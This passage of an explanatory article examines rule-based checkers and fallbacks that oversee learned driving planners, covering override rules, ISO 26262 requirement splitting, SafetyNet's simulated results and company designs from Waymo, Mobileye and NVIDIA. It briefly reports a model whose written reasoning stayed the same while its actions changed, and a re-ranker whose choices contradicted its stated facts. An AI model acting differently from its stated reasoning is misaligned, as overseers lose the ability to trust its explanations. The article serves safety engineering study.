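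Removing the facts changed the re-ranker's choice in more than a third of the frames, so it did use them. Yet its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet in only about half of the frames. A decision can therefore depend on a readable description and still contradict it. Both learned components scored below the frozen planner even without facts, so a better design might use the same information better.

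With the fact check, a reviewer can see which rule and which fact led to each change in the path. But the fact was often wrong. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them. The vision-language model also missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the check does not change the path for a red light that is missing from the fact sheet. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain from the fact check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

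Most of the improvement in the study came from a learned path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, which used no stated facts about the scene and raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. Using the stated stopping distance to limit how far the car could go added only 0.3, within the noise, and lowered the score by 2 points on a benchmark of ordinary scenes. The limit helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, whether the stated distance was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the benefit in those scenes came simply from stopping earlier.

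The study therefore supports using a fact check to make decisions traceable, but it is only weak evidence that the model's facts improve the driving. It also tested only one planner, in simulation. If all 32 paths broke a rule, the system drove the planner's original choice, so the fact check could not guarantee anything about the path.

### A checker with a fallback

A checker with a fallback replaces the rejected path with another action. The simplest kind is an override rule, which Katz (2020) writes as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩ in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*. If condition P holds for a network's inputs and condition Q holds for its outputs, the system overrides the network's output with action α. On the motorway, P could be that the gap is below the minimum, Q that the planned trajectory does not slow the car, and α braking.

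Suppose Car 1 has just moved into the middle lane, 20 metres ahead of the self-driving car, and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. The checker and fallback might work like this:

1. The learned planner proposes to hold its speed, so its six waypoints are 15 metres apart.
2. The checker finds a gap of 20 metres in its scene model. The minimum is 34, so it can accept only trajectories that slow the car, and it rejects this one.
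3. The planner's second proposal is to move into the right lane. The checker rejects that too, because the car would draw level with Car 3 within a second while moving towards it.
4. The fallback keeps the car in its lane and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.
5. After half a second, the car has slowed to 27 metres per second. If Car 1 has held its speed, the gap is almost 21 metres and the minimum has fallen to 18, so the learned planner can take over again.

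The safety argument for this design does not require anyone to understand the planner. Katz models the neural network as a component that may produce any of its possible outputs, and the argument for a checker can treat a learned planner in the same way. Call a scene recoverable if the fallback could keep the car safe from there. The car then stays safe, whatever the learned planner proposes, if all of these conditions hold:

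- The drive begins in a recoverable scene.
- The checker's scene model is accurate to within the errors that its rules allow for.
- The checker accepts a trajectory only if the car can follow it safely until the next check and will still be in a recoverable scene at that point.
- Whenever the checker rejects a trajectory, the fallback takes over in time and keeps the car safe until it has stopped or the checker accepts a new trajectory.
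- Other road users, and the car's own brakes and steering, stay within the limits that the checker assumes.

The proof works by induction from one check to the next, like the proof for the safe-distance rule. Builders can retrain the planner without redoing the proof, which is the design's main attraction. An end-to-end system can also have such a checker, as long as the checker gets a scene model from a separate source.

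However, the claim is conditional, and if a condition fails, safety depends on the planner again. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10 hours and the checker misses one in 10,000 of them. A dangerous path then gets through once every 100,000 hours. If the planner proposes dangerous paths ten times as often, one gets through every 10,000 hours. Retraining could also lead the planner to make a new kind of mistake that the checker is worse at catching.

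The checker may also become complex. Katz points out that engineers often discover a network's faults after deployment and add a rule for each one. Eventually it can become unclear which rule takes priority when several apply. A proof about the checker has to cover those interactions, and engineers have to redo the proof whenever they add a rule.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Part 9 of ISO 26262 gives builders another reason to use this design. It lets them split a safety requirement between redundant components and develop some of those components less rigorously than the original ASIL demands. The permitted splits are easy to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because the parts of an ASIL D requirement must add up to 4:

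- D and QM
- C and A
- B and B.

For example, the requirement that the car must not accelerate into a vehicle ahead is ASIL D. With the first split, the learned planner could be rated QM, while the checker and fallback would have to meet ASIL D. The builder would no longer have to apply the standard's methods for ASIL D software to a neural network, for which many of them are unsuitable.

The standard's two main conditions are that each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself and that the parts must be sufficiently independent. No single cause may make both parts fail, and a failure in one must not make the other fail. A planner and a checker on the same computer could both stop if its power supply fails, or the planner could overload the processor and delay the checker. Engineers can deal with many such problems by using separate hardware or by reserving memory and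 computing time for the checker.

It is harder to separate the planner's information about the traffic from the checker's. If both use the same object list, neither can account for a car missing from it, so they are not independent with respect to that failure. Whatever supplies the checker's scene model must also meet the checker's ASIL. If that is a neural network, the builder still has to argue that a learned component is safe, but in perception instead of planning.

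Splitting the requirement also reduces the required rigour only for malfunctions. When perception works as designed but still misses a car in heavy spray, ISO 21448 applies, and the builder has to show separately that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How a checker can fail

A checker that shares the planner's perception cannot catch a bad decision about a car that this perception missed. A second perception system reduces this risk, but the two scene models will sometimes disagree. Sadat and colleagues raised this objection to industry's separate fail-safe systems in 2020, arguing that it is not easy to decide which system to trust when the main one and the backup differ.

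Braking whenever either system reports an obstacle is cautious, but the car then brakes for the false alarms of both. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can trigger braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat missed dangers and "ghosts", where the car reacts to a danger that is not there, as two separate kinds of safety-critical error. They propose following the majority of three independently engineered subsystems. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², where c allows for some dependence between the failures, and the same bound applies to ghosts.

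Strict rules cause needless interventions even when perception is perfect. A planner that learned from people who follow at 25 metres will keep proposing that distance. A checker that requires 34 metres would keep rejecting those proposals in dense traffic, and the fallback would control the car much of the time.

A plan can be correctly rejected but too late to prevent a collision. Suppose Car 1 cuts in at 20 metres and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car behind starts braking at 6 metres per second squared at the same instant, it only just avoids a collision. A delay of a twentieth of a second causes a collision, and a delay of half a second causes one at a relative speed of about 35 km/h. The faulty Chalmers controller also intervened too late.

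Sometimes the fallback has no safe option. If Car 1 cuts in at 10 metres and brakes that hard, braking at 6 cannot prevent a collision. The left lane may be free, since Car 1 has just left it, but a fallback that can only brake in its own lane cannot use it. In Katz's model, a system stops running when its rules have blocked every output. A moving car needs another response, such as choosing the least harmful collision, which requires a way to compare harms.

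*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an architecture that partly addresses this problem by running several planners and choosing between them. If one planner's path is too risky, another may find a way around the danger, so the car depends less on its last-resort manoeuvre. The car still needs a capable fallback. When every path is dangerous, including the fallback's, the architecture does not select the one that exposes people to the least risk. It also does not detect brake or steering failures.

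### Measured results

Few studies have measured how well checkers work with learned planners, and Guan and colleagues list safety assurance while driving among the field's open challenges. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from the self-driving division of Woven Planet, a Toyota company, provides the most useful results. Its planner was a neural network that took detected road users and a detailed map as input and had learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco.

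A rule-based layer checked whether the car could physically follow each trajectory, whether the trajectory broke traffic rules such as stopping at red lights, and whether it came too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated alternatives that kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It then chose the acceptable alternative closest to the network's plan.

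The team simulated the planner with and without this layer, using recordings that they had kept out of training:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With checker and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling behind the recorded drive at a much lower speed | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checking layer removed 95% of the collisions. In one case, the network had planned a path into the side of a bus, apparently because it treated all vehicles as about the same size. With the checks, the car was slow more often, but harsh braking did not increase. With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. This supports the design's central idea that a good checker can make safety depend much less on the planner.

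However, the results fall well short of the conditional claim. The car had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or about one every 217 miles, counting any approach to within 5 centimetres as a collision. This rate is uncertain because the test recordings lasted 80 hours. If the car averaged 15 miles an hour, it covered 1,200 miles and had only five or six collisions.

Vitelli and colleagues write of safety "guarantees", but their checker compared each path with a forecast of what other road users would do, not with everything they could do. In one simulated failure, the checker accepted a path close to the line dividing the car from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and from that position the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

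The simulations also provide little evidence about errors in shared perception. They rebuilt the traffic from the recorded output of the car's own perception system, so a pedestrian that system had missed would be absent from the simulation and could not trigger the checker or be counted in a collision.

The team later drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, which is much too short a distance to show a low crash rate. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the time. A fallback that drives this much has to be a competent planner itself, and the safety case has to include evidence about how it drives.

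*The Safety Shell* reports that, in its own comparison of architectures, a three-channel version was safer than every two-channel system and kept the car driving more of the time. A two-channel version also did better than a rival design in tests where the car detected an object late. These results support having more than one planner to choose from, but detecting an object late is a milder problem than never detecting it.

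### What Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA claim

Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA all describe combined designs, but these descriptions are company claims. The designs differ most in how the checker works and how separate it is from the learned planner.

The design Waymo described in 2025 has a readable list of objects and a separate layer that checks trajectories. The company's vice president of onboard software explained such caution to Axios in 2026 by saying that even the best AI models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot click "refresh". Waymo calls the checking layer independent but says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If learned parts help decide which trajectories pass, Waymo cannot show that the checker is correct just by proving a few fixed rules. It also needs test evidence for the learned parts.

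The validation layer's independence is also hard to judge. In the 2025 account, the same decoder generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the trajectory and its validation. Neither account explains whether the layer has its own perception. Testing has a similar problem, because Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving from one foundation model. The company warns that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same model may miss some of the same things the driver misses.

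Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes combining end-to-end learning with separate components for sensing, planning and acting. In an undated slide deck, Mobileye adds analytic calculations, including RSS, and a method for combining redundant systems called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The method handles questions such as where the lane is, for which a majority vote doesn't work because three systems can give three different answers. The primary system gives an answer and the guardian judges whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer.

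The car gets a wrong answer only if at least two of the three systems fail. Either the guardian accepts a wrong answer from the primary, or the car uses a wrong fallback after the primary or the guardian has failed. If each system fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 3ε². Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases would together give a wrong answer at most 3 times in a million. Mobileye acknowledges that this bound requires independence, but independence is hard to achieve, for the same reasons as with redundant sensors.

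Mobileye is also adding a layer that reasons more slowly about context. Its chief executive said it sits above the layer that analyses the surroundings and computes trajectories in real time (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Keeping the two layers separate should make it easier to argue that a mistake in the slower one can't disable the faster one.

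NVIDIA's design is closest to the checker and fallback described earlier. A diagram by NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model beside a modular system with its own perception, prediction and planning. The system applies safety guardrails, and the car then follows either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, which should make them easier to verify than a checker with learned parts. It also describes the modular system's perception and planning as safety-certified. The end-to-end model is Alpamayo, from the same family as the model whose written reasoning stayed the same while its actions changed. With a separate checker, the safety argument would not need to rely on Alpamayo's written reasoning.

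The design is already on sale in a driver-assistance system. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, says the Mercedes-Benz CLA has both an end-to-end model and a conventional system, which provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The car achieved the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme. That score covers crash protection and assistance functions such as emergency braking, so it does not measure how reliably the conventional system catches the end-to-end model's mistakes. In these accounts, neither NVIDIA nor Waymo reports how often the checker rejects a path or how many dangerous paths it misses, and an outside assessor would need both figures to judge it.
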